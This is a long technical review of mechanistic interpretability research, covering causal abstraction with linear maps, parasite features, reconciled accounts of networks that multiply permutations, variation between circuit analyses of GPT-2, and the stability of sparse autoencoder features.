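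The severity of this problem depends on how often networks use non-linear codes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small recurrent networks that were trained to repeat sequences of symbols and store them in nested "onion" patterns that no linear map can separate. They also mention a model trained on the board game Othello, which researchers first reported to represent the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues found a linear code once they asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A code may therefore look non-linear because the analyst has chosen the wrong variables.

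In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues thought the evidence for non-linear encoding was already strong, citing work in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They disagree partly about what "linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out that plane, so Geiger, Harding and Icard count the circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

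Comparing the scores of different maps does not settle the question. The linear scores followed the Pythia model's own progress more closely than the non-linear ones did, and Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they could not give an argument for it. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Neuroscientists, who also use linear maps to compare brains with models, have the same disagreement about whether these maps allow too much or too little.

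### The dispute over dormant pathways

An earlier dispute had shown that linear maps can mislead. In a paper first released in 2023, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion". It requires one direction that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and a "dormant" direction that stays constant on normal inputs but would change the output if moved.

For example, suppose the first of two units is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, and later layers ignore it. The second unit is always 0, but the output would change if it rose to 1. Take (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Swapping the first unit, the second unit or both doesn't change the output. But an analyst could rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap only the coordinate along the diagonal (1, 1). The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along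 the diagonal is (1, 1). The swap therefore changes the base to (0, 1), and because the second unit is now 1, the output changes. The diagonal appears to store the variable, although the network never uses it that way.

Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on the null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in 2024 that a direction a network really uses may lie partly in this null space, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For example, a network might store a variable along the diagonal but read only the second unit. A swap along the diagonal would also change the ignored first unit, but it would still be a correct intervention on the variable.

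Wu and colleagues seem right that an intervention is not discredited just because it involves the null space. But the two-unit example is still misleading, despite their reply. Part of the dispute between the two papers was also about what it means for a representation to cause an output, and more swaps could not have resolved that.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the problem arises even without a dormant direction. They imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone then adds a unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Yet a linear map can tie this unit to the direction that controls the verb, and swaps will then make it look as if the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women.

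They call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. If V has a single coordinate, a swap under a linear map has the form

$$h' = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$$

The intervention moves the activations along w by the difference between source and base along r. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. Other linear maps allow them to differ, so r can track the subject's gender while movement along w pushes the verb towards the plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two groups of inputs are compact enough, and far enough apart along r, relative to the push needed to change the output. Rotations can also produce parasites, but only under stricter conditions.

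Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotates the whole layer and then applies a further linear map to two of the new coordinates. They first tried to make gender control verb number in real models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best such map multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so restricting the maps to rotations did not reduce the effect in that model.

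No one would propose this algorithm for English, so the result is not much of a problem by itself. Their other main test concerned an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable to store whether to carry a one. Replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the swap test with high accuracy.

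Three further checks counted against it:

- In the plane that the map had picked out, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model Pythia-1B really does compute, the two could line up.
- Removing the whole plane from the activations barely affected addition. Accuracy went from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1.
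- The same information about carrying could change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, instead of 10, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. It is hard to believe that the model stores a variable for adding 7 whenever there is a one to carry.

The last check is the most convincing, because it shows that the method would have confirmed almost any effect the researchers asked for. The removal test is weaker because language models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out. These checks don't prove that Llama has no carry variable, since it might have one in a non-linear form.

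All three checks use evidence from inside the network, and together they undermined an interpretation that had passed the intervention test. But a finding of parasitism also requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, which the paper does not formally define. It gives only conditions that should usually be sufficient. In the gender case, the authors rely on their knowledge of English, an independent standard. Such knowledge may not exist for a variable that nobody understands in advance.

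### Ways to restrict the map

Researchers could prefer the simplest map that reaches a given score. A similar debate arose about probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. Proposals included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, that debate was never resolved. Preferring simple maps means assuming that networks store variables in ways that look simple within the analyst's chosen family of functions. The analyst can compare trained with untrained networks, as in the Pythia experiments, but this does not show how much extra complexity a higher score is worth.

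A requirement that the map work on new kinds of input is easier to test, and any study could include such a test. The maps for indirect object identification scored well on new sentences with familiar names, but poorly when the names differed from those used in training. This suggests that the maps had memorised names instead of finding a general variable for their order.

A map can pass this test even when the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the sentence positive or negative. The test sentences used none of the nouns or adjectives from training, yet the swap made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label. The map generalised because the model separates food from entertainment and has a direction that controls sentiment, even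 though it doesn't use topic to determine sentiment.

Analysts could also reject any swap that produces activations the network never has on normal inputs. This would exclude dormant directions and the toy example, where the activations had to be pairs such as (3, 0). Analysts would need to recognise the normal range, which they can at least estimate from many inputs. But parasite features may pass this test too, since their steering direction can be active in normal use, and a swap may produce activations that the network has on other inputs.

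A stricter definition of abstraction might help. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose one that requires each step of the algorithm, and not just the overall effects of interventions, to correspond to some arrangement of the network's parts. In principle a researcher can check this, because she has access to every part. The condition assumes that the network's computation divides up in the same way as the algorithm's, and Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions will satisfy it.

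Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (October 2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, approached the problem by asking what a map may mix together. They start from blocks, groups of coordinates that together encode one concept. Some learning methods can recover each block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates undetermined, a property known as block identifiability. Zaghw and colleagues prove that this freedom does not break any abstraction built on the blocks. One may apply any reversible function, even a non-linear one, to the coordinates inside a block and then move the coordinates to new positions, as long as one keeps track of where each block went. Any transformation outside this class breaks at least one such abstraction, although a particular one may survive.

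They illustrate the damage with two binary coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in its own block. Suppose an analyst replaces $x_1$ with $y_1$, the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and keeps $x_2$ as $y_2$. This loses no information, but it changes how she intervenes on $x_1$. Before, she could set $x_1$ to 0 directly. Now she has to copy $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value she writes depends on the current value of $y_2$. She also needs both new coordinates to recover $x_1$, since neither encodes it alone.

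This result improves on the choice between linear and non-linear maps because it permits curved codes within a concept and forbids only mixing between concepts. However, the theorem assumes that each block already corresponds to one concept. Zaghw and colleagues were able to test the idea in a small experiment on synthetic data by training autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) independently. An intervention designed for one autoencoder had approximately the intended effect when transferred to another. For a language model, however, nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the blocks against. In the exclusive-or network, the serial-number map mixes both units into every new coordinate, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. But the analyst could reject the map for that reason only if they already knew that the two units were the right blocks.

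## Two accounts of a network that multiplies permutations, and how they were reconciled

Researchers have made progress on at least one dispute without knowing the right answer in advance. It concerned small networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a row of objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and concluded that the networks check which families of permutations the answer belongs to. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. (The lead author, Wilson Wu, is not the Wu from the dispute over dormant pathways.)

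### Permutations and the task

Three objects in places 1, 2 and 3 have six permutations. One leaves every object where it is, three swap two objects, and two move all three in a cycle. Doing one permutation after another always gives one of the six. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 2 and 3, and then x swaps the objects in places 1 and 2. The object that started in place 1 ends up in place 2, the one from place 2 in place 3, and the one from place 3 in place 1. This combined permutation is the product xy, with y applied first. The order matters, because doing x first would have sent the object from place 1 to place 3.

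A group is a collection of operations that combine in this way, each with one that undoes it. Mathematicians write $S_3$ for the permutations of three objects and $S_5$ for the 120 permutations of five. The networks receive two permutations, x and y, and must output their product. $S_5$ has 14,400 possible pairs.

The networks have a single hidden layer, with 128 units in the main experiments. Each unit looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. Each unit then raises or lowers the score of every possible answer z in proportion to its activation:

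$$\text{score}(z)=\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big]$$

Here $l_i$ and $r_i$ are unit i's tables of numbers for x and y, and $u_i$ is its table of effects on the answers. The networks also add a constant to each answer's score, then output the answer with the highest score. The dispute was about how such simple arithmetic can produce the product of two permutations.

### The matrix account

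If we picture three places as the corners of an equilateral triangle, a swap is a reflection of the triangle and a cycle is a rotation by 120 degrees. Each movement has a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. Mathematicians call any assignment of matrices with this property a representation, a sense of the word unrelated to representing content. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't break down into smaller ones. $S_5$ has seven of these. One is the sign, a single number that is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

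Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them in its hidden layer. For each possible answer z, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z and adds the numbers on the diagonal, a sum called the trace. The trace is largest when z is xy, because the two matrices then cancel and leave the matrix that changes nothing. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for the others.

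They had several kinds of evidence for this. In their main network, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The tables for x and y consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two sets of matrices. Of the 128 hidden units, 7 dealt with the sign, 119 with the standard representation, and 2 were always off. After a change of basis, the researchers could read the product matrix off the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the part of the hidden activations corresponding to the standard product matrix raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from giving every answer the same score.

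### The coset account

Stander and colleagues described the same kind of network in terms of subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

In their worked example from $S_5$, a unit's number for x is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which coset x belongs to. Its number for y takes the same five values for a related set of cosets. The two numbers cancel if and only if the product moves the object in place 1 to place 5. So if the unit is active, the product does not make that move. Tests for all 25 pairs of places are enough to identify the product.

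They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. In over 99.2 per cent of the hidden units, the unit's numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations, and usually varied very little within each coset. Removing the units that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. Interventions also gave the results expected if the units work by cancellation. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one input reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing the signs for both inputs left it at 100 per cent.

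Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the sign representation. They also proved that a network that counted the cosets xy and z share would still produce scores that correlate with traces. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so cosets and representations cannot correspond one to one.

### One structure behind both accounts

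Wu and colleagues examined which combinations of matrix entries each unit used. They found that the units use a finite set of vectors, which the matrices permute. For $S_4$ the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and for $S_5$ they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

For $S_3$, the vectors $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ can point to the corners of the triangle. If a permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 2, its matrix moves $b_1$ to $b_2$. Measured along a suitable direction $a$ in the plane, the corners for places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1.

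Nine units are then enough to multiply permutations, one for each possible move from a place j to a place i. The unit's number for x is the value of the place from which x brings an object to i. Its number for y is minus the value of the place to which y sends the object in j. If these are the same place, then xy moves the object from j to i, and the two numbers cancel. For the swaps x and y from the earlier example, the units have these values:

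| Move | Number for x | Number for y | Sum | Activation | Does xy make this move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 to 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 to 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no |

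Each active unit subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that makes its move, and adds half its activation to the other scores. The right answer makes none of the three excluded moves and scores 2. The other five answers score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1.

An analyst looking for either cosets or matrices would find them in this network. The "1 to 2" unit has the same number for both permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 2, and those two permutations form a coset. The unit's number for x is also $b_i^\top \rho(x)\,a$, a fixed combination of the entries of ρ(x), the matrix for x. The traces for the six answers even explain 80 per cent of the variance in the scores, although each unit only compares two numbers and none of them multiplies matrices.

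Neither pattern implies the other. The trace is a combination of matrix entries, but it is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing and lower for all the others, so it is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member. A table that has 1 for permutations that leave place 1 unchanged and 0 for the rest is constant on cosets, but it mixes the triangle's matrices with a constant, which belongs to a different representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a table has both patterns exactly when it has the vector structure.

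Between them, the two earlier papers had already described everything about a single table, but not how the units fit together. All the units for a given representation use the same direction a, every pair of vectors in a set has at least one unit, and each unit's effect on the answers matches its numbers for x and y. This is why, in the $S_3$ example, all 36 pairs of inputs produce the same six scores, attached to different answers.

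The vectors also explain why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than a variant that also multiplies each matrix by the permutation's sign, a question their paper had left open. Both representations use matrices of the same size, but the smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the variant. With a unit for every pair of vectors, the standard representation needs 25 of the 128 available units, and the variant needs 100.

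Wu and colleagues also showed that the interventions could not have confirmed the coset account. They repeated the interventions on networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the group formed by these remainders are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. But every intervention had an effect in the same direction as before. For example, reversing the sign for one input again reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing it for both inputs left accuracy at 99.69 per cent.

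### Turning an interpretation into a guarantee

To test their own account, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Researchers turn an interpretation into a program that inspects a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. An interpretation does well if its program is faster than this exhaustive check and the guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretations, notes that this method assesses an interpretation's accuracy and simplicity together.

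The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network's right answer beats the runner-up.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs of inputs for which the margin is too large for these differences to overturn.

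In the $S_3$ example, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If no score in the real network is off by more than 0.7, the margin can shrink by at most 1.4, so the right answer still scores highest. If scores may be off by 0.8, the program can't guarantee the right answer, even if the network always gives it. The same six scores recur for every pair, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once to find the margin.

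A guarantee based on a wrong interpretation is still true, but it is weak. The interpretation leads to an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, so the differences exceed the margin and the guaranteed accuracy falls towards zero.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Checking a network's accuracy by trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on vectors took 0.75 seconds. The difference grows with the size of the group, because the number of steps increases with the cube of that size for the exhaustive method and with its square for the program. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. A program based on the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues did not build a program for the matrix account, which does not specify how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication.

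The coset program's failure doesn't refute the coset account. That account leaves many weights unspecified, and the program had to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They consider a tight guarantee strong evidence for an interpretation, but a poor one only weak evidence against it.

The threefold speed-up also includes only the time needed to check an interpretation, not the time needed to find one. The search was fragile, so the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the interpretation with the best guarantee. The guarantees are still valid, because the program checks the weights whatever interpretation it receives.

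### The networks that did not fit

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit the vector account. (These are not the 45 with good guarantees.) In some, the direction a varied from unit to unit, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. The reported averages imply that these 45 networks received practically no guarantee. So the 55 networks that fell short of 95 per cent were these 45 and another 10 that fit the account but had looser bounds.

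Networks whose direction varied tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. Wu and colleagues speculate that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum over pairs. The vector account did about as well on $S_4$, where 48 per cent of the networks did not fit it, but much worse on the group of even permutations of five objects, where 78 per cent did not.

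All 100 networks trained on $S_5$ had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so an analyst relying on either one would have had no reason to suspect that 45 of the networks worked differently from the rest. The failed guarantees led Wu and colleagues to look for the differences, and this may be the best argument for the method. The method settled the dispute for about half of the networks, where both patterns turned out to be parts of one mechanism, and it identified the networks that nobody could yet fully explain.

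### Whether two accounts could tie on this test

Compact proofs make one kind of tie from the exclusive-or networks less likely. In those networks, two circuits in different places could both pass because researchers tested each one separately. In a compact proof, anything an interpretation leaves out counts as a possible error, so an analyst who describes only one of two parallel pathways will usually get a poor guarantee.

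But one interpretation may give a tighter guarantee and another a faster program, and there is no agreed way to weigh speed against tightness. Preferring fast programs is also a way of preferring simplicity, as is preferring sparse circuits, which did not single out one explanation in the exclusive-or networks.

Two accounts can also tie exactly, as the $S_3$ example shows. We can describe its nine units without triangles, matrices or vectors by saying that each place has a value and each unit subtracts one place's value from another's. This description leads to the same idealised network, and so to the same guarantee in the same time. The test cannot determine whether the number 1 stands for place 1 or for the position of a corner along a line. The tie is harmless here because each description translates into the other. A tie would matter more for the image classifier whose "dog" direction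 might stand for dogs or for fluffy-looking things, since two analysts could agree on every weight and still disagree about what the direction represents.

The method is also hard to apply to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested it on one-layer models with a toy task and identified the main obstacle as small errors that follow no pattern and accumulate.

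### Clocks, pizzas and approximate cosets

A similar dispute concerned modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two algorithms that do this by placing the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points and finds the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the average, which requires only absolute values.

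McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together if one counts in steps of a suitable size. For example, 56, 0, 11 and 22 are neighbours if one counts in elevens and keeps the remainder after dividing by 67. Units become active on approximate cosets that contain the right answer, and a few different step sizes are enough to single it out. The pattern held in several types of network with up to four layers.

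This reconciles the two algorithms by describing them in less detail, so the shared description doesn't show whether a particular network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, reconciled the matrix and coset accounts by adding detail. *On the geometry and topology of representations (2025)* proposes a unification similar to the one for clocks and pizzas. Two points, one on each of two circles, correspond to a single point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under this hypothesis, all the networks compute the same map from the torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate steps.

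McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, although their experiments cover only modular addition. They treat the coset paper as refuting the matrix account and do not cite the work that reconciled the two.

Later theoretical work on training supports the matrix account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each hidden unit towards a single irreducible representation and its mirror image, and aligns the unit's tables for x, y and the answers in the way Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes units that square their input instead of applying ReLU, training on every pair of inputs, and an approximation to the loss that holds while the scores are small. It covers each unit separately and doesn't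 derive the finite set of vectors that produces the cosets.

*Sequential Group Composition (2026)* predicts that networks are more likely to learn representations with smaller matrices, and that this tendency is slight with two inputs but stronger for longer sequences. The standard representation and its variant have matrices of the same size, so this tendency can't explain why the standard one is more common, but the number of vectors can.

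### When two interpretations count as the same

Researchers needed a proof specific to groups to determine whether the matrix and coset accounts amount to the same thing. In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed a general criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The matrix and coset patterns are not equivalent by this criterion, because a table of numbers can have either one without the other, even though the trained networks had both. Together, the two patterns are equivalent to the vector structure, at least for a single table.

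Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva devised an approximate test that doesn't require naming the algorithms. They make variants of two networks by altering parts that don't affect each network's behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can convert each into the other. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as would happen by chance if the interpretations were the same.

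They tried this on the six handwritten networks for the ten-number task, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same interpretation scored high. The four that sort the list averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with the two that count, so the score also reflected how different the procedures were. On the name-completion task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

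The test compares networks, so it doesn't directly settle a dispute about a single one. An analyst could build a network by hand for each rival account and see which of them the trained network matches, but the result would depend on the level of abstraction she chose. To make the variants, she would also have to know which parts of the trained network don't matter. That is difficult in a model like GPT-2, which has several circuits for the name-completion task that share few connections. A part outside one circuit may belong to another.

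## One language model, many analysts

In indirect object identification, the model has to continue a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. GPT-2 has many working circuits for this task, so the one an analyst finds depends partly on how she searches. In August 2026, Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* measured this dependence by repeating the search thousands of times with different settings, all taken from published software.

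### Seven choices and thousands of analyses

To find a circuit, an analyst scores each of GPT-2's 32,491 connections for its effect on the answer, keeps the highest-scoring ones and checks whether they account for the model's behaviour. This requires seven choices, and Mahale calls a full set of them a specification. The plan had 18,480 specifications, but a software error crashed one of the seven scoring methods, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 each produced one that did.

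A fixed program then turned every circuit into a short statement of the kind that a company might file with a regulator. The statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement c, it is

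$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2 per cent, and with nine possible statements it can't go much above 88.9 per cent. All nine statements occurred. The most common, from 41.1 per cent of the specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Analysts could try to reduce the disagreement by standardising one of the choices. The last column of the table gives the flip rate that would remain.

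| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | how to measure whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | what to put in place of the activations she removes | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | which quantity to use when scoring connections | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Threshold | how good a circuit has to be | 3 | 70.7% |
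| Corruption | which altered sentences supply replacement activations | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | which version of the test sentences to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | which sample of sentences to use | 5 | 73.1% |

The choice of metric makes the most difference, but even if all the analysts used the same metric, most pairs would still make different statements. The random seed has almost no effect, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the disagreement.

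### Circuits of very different sizes

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections used by either. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and such differences in size limit how much two circuits can overlap. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1 per cent with it. Given the number of circuits at each size, about 47 per cent of the pairs could not have exceeded 4 per cent, whatever connections they contained. The low median therefore reflects differences in size more than differences in location.

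The two most common statements may also be easier to reconcile than they seem. Mahale considers them contradictory because one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late ones. But all the circuits with 10,000 connections led to the early-layer statement, and a circuit of that size could also include a few late-layer connections.

Mahale tried to remove the distorting effect of circuit size by dropping size from the statements and comparing only circuits with equal numbers of connections. The average flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent, but the rate varied sharply with circuit size. In a version that kept the size label, circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections always gave the same statement, while 34 to 58 per cent of pairs disagreed at each smaller size.

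Random circuits of the same sizes had a worse flip rate in that version, 42.3 per cent compared with 27.5 per cent for the circuits that the searches found, so the searches do pick up something about the model. The advantage comes from circuits with 200 connections or fewer. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch all 156 of GPT-2's components and always lead to the same statement.

Different circuits might still do the same thing, as Makou and colleagues found for models that copy sequences. To check this, Mahale recorded which sentences each circuit got right. The circuits got similar numbers of sentences right, and pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of sentences on average. This was barely more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

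One reason may be that many of these circuits were poor explanations. The smallest, which made up a third of the total, chose the right name of the two about 51 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Over half of the circuits passed on a single metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed. A circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone. An analyst who had checked accuracy would have rejected many of them, especially since even Chen and colleagues' circuit of three connections did much better. But poor accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including the largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time.

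The experiment covers one small model and one task. Mahale had fixed the criteria for repeating it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so. The strictest figure, 27.1 per cent, is the fairest summary of how far competent analysts might disagree about where the behaviour is located in GPT-2.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for one list of features

Circuit searches use the model's own components. Many researchers look for more meaningful parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list called a dictionary. Researchers treat each item, which has its own direction in activation space, as a feature.

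The autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that number and adds up the results:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here h is the layer's activations, z lists how active the features are, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, the b terms are constants, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse. One way to keep z sparse is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of its entries, and another, called TopK, is to keep only the k largest. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and name it, or ask a language model to do so.

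Many hoped the result would be a complete inventory of what a model represents, which they could search for signs of deception, for example. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that this hope assumes there is a unique, objective way to divide a network into features. This assumption is usually called the strong feature hypothesis, after an essay they cite, Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). If it is true, autoencoders that work well should converge on the same list of features.

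The training objective does not guarantee that a dictionary's features match the ones the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. Suppose that the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, and that a blue square produces their sum, which has length √2. The six-feature dictionary needs two features with an activation of 1 each, so the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 2. The nine-feature dictionary needs only its "blue square" feature, whose direction also has length 1, so the activation and the penalty are both √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the network's activations perfectly,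 but training favours the combinations because their penalty is lower, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Unrelated directions would rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to right angles.

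Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent, and about 35 per cent of one dictionary's features appeared in none of eight others. Many of the missing features were easy to interpret. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, and another run had nothing like it.

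Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52 per cent of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Barez and colleagues similarly report in their survey that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, although often fewer than half of all features recur when the seed changes.

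The unstable features together occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The same plane can be described with many different sets of axes, and each run produced its own. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore only reflect a choice of coordinates. In those cases, a claim about the region would hold for any seed, even if a claim about one feature in it might not. The researchers don't think they have shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

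The share of stable features also depends on the autoencoder's design. In an older type that uses the penalty, trained on the same layer of GPT-2, 81 per cent of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but its reconstructions captured 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK, but only to about 8 per cent.

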